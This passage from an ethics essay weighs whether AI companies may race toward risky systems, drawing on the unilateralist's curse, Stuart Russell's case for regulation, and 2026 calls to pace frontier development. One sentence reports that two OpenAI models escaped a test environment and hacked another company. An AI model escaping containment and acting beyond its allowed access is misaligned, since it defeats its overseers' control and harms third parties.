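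The two companies also can't both be right that they are the safer one. Suppose either company, working alone and without rushing, would actually create a 15% risk. The race creates an 18% risk, so together they raised the risk by three points, although each joined because it expected to lower it by two.

Alpha also has to be very sure that Beta would build anyway. Suppose Beta will certainly build if Alpha does, but might stay out otherwise. By Alpha's own figures, including the three points for haste, building is safer only if Beta is more than 90% likely to go ahead alone. Alpha has an interest in believing this, because otherwise it can't present its project as a public service.

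### The unilateralist's curse

The person who starts the race may have good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who care only about the common good, any one of whom can start a project that affects all the others. If each follows her own judgement, the group will start such projects more often than it should, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

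Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of five laboratories has a 90% chance of realising this. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead, rising to 88% with 20 laboratories. In practice these chances may be lower, because laboratories that read the same research tend to make the same mistakes.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions. The winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a developer who wants to go ahead when equally well-informed colleagues have refused should suspect that he has underestimated the danger.

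In an entry for the Effective Altruism Forum, Schubert (2022) gives other examples, including leaks about weapons technology, geoengineering by a single country and the introduction of rabbits to Australia. The suggested remedies are to decide as a group, to deliberate before acting or to defer to the others' views. If the five laboratories went ahead only when at least three voted in favour, the chance of starting the harmful project would fall from 41% to just under 1%. If all five had to agree, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, they would block it 41% of the time. Giving everyone on earth a veto would cause the same problem on a larger scale.

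*The Unilateralist's Curse* recommends a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should give weight to the group's judgement rather than act only on their own. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, by the first paper's own admission, history doesn't clearly support this. Many whistle-blowers and inventors did good by ignoring what most people thought. This is a strong objection to a general rule of conformity, but it carries less weight for a gamble with extinction, because people could usually correct past innovators' mistakes and extinction would leave no one to do so.

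The curse explains why good intentions don't settle whether the developers' gamble is permissible. The housemate fired out of contempt or for a thrill, but a scientist who sincerely wants to cure disease may impose a much larger risk because he is more hopeful than his colleagues. The curse and the replacement defence can also reinforce each other when the most optimistic developer starts and more cautious ones follow because they don't trust him to be careful.

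### Russell's case against governments

In AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Stuart Russell says some heads of AI companies have told him privately that they want to stop but can't alone. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that, according to Russell, Amodei is the only one who has publicly said "I wish I could stop". Another, unnamed chief executive told Russell that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because it would make governments regulate.

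Nobody outside those conversations can check the private remarks. Even if they are accurate, "cannot" is too strong. An executive can still stop, even if investors would fire them for it. A man whose employer ordered him to fire the revolver at a stranger would have to refuse and lose his job. But an executive can't stop everyone else by refusing.

Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, describes the executives as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. But he also reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they would stop if everyone else did. If they mean it, they are in the same position as Alpha and Beta, who would each stay out if they could trust the other to do so. They would then mainly need a way to check what their rivals were doing.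 If a company would prefer to carry on alone and take the whole market, someone would also have to enforce an agreement to stop.

Russell concludes that governments have a duty to act. A government can bind all the companies in its territory, so none of them falls behind a domestic rival by obeying. He wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of harm. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares this to the rules for aeroplanes and medicines, which companies can't sell until they have shown them to be safe. He says that merely slowing down is like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60.

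The duty of governments doesn't cancel the duty of companies. If the police see a man aiming a revolver at a stranger and do nothing, they are at fault, but he is no less guilty. Governments also compete with each other. Bove notes that China and the European Union have been stricter about AI, while the Trump administration has tried to scrap most US state-level rules. A government that fears a foreign rival can use the replacement defence just as a company can, and no higher authority exists to stop them all.

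### Can anyone put the gun down?

The roulette comparison assumes that the shot is avoidable, since the stranger is safe if the man puts the revolver down. Events in 2026 tested this assumption for AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of being able to slow development.

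The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) states that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, Shantanu Jain, who works at OpenAI, said that it is in each company's and country's interest to accelerate as hard as possible, even if it is not in humanity's.

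This supports Russell's account of the pressure, but the letter asked only for a way to slow automated research, without asking anyone to use it. The signatories also disagreed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought controlling the pace of research would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

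In September, Amodei went further and wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei explained that the other two need cooperation from other companies or states, and that some forms of cooperation between companies are legally difficult without government support. He also said that pacing doesn't mean halting model training.

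The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators, and said companies needn't wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before starting this work. OpenAI had already paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. This shows that a leading company can pause briefly without being forced to, but it is weak evidence about a pause of a year or two, the extra time Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

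Others rejected the idea or distrusted the people proposing it. Russell told NDTV he was disappointed that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with Amodei and that President Trump believed the story about AI's risks was a hoax. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to go public. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but cautions against using it to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with China. These are reasons to doubt that the leading companies should write the rules, but they don't show that a slowdown is impossible or unwise.

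Governments have more power to stop a release than the companies' complaints might suggest. Gilman reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after its release, because the model had shown alarming abilities in cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. The order shows that a state can quickly stop a company under its authority, but it couldn't have stopped a laboratory in another country. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

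The answer therefore depends on who is supposed to put the gun down. Each company can refuse to fire its own gun, but it can't make everyone safe that way. The companies and governments could prevent the shot if they all acted together, and nothing that happened in 2026 suggests otherwise. This is difficult because each wants assurance that the others will hold fire too.

A company therefore still has duties even if it is right that stopping alone would achieve little. It can publish what it knows about the danger, let outsiders check its work, promise to stop if its rivals do, and support laws that would bind them all. If it lobbies against such laws while claiming that only competition keeps it in the race, it is helping to preserve the competitive pressure it cites as its excuse. Likewise, the housemate who fires only to forestall the intruder loses that excuse if he keeps the police out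 when they arrive.
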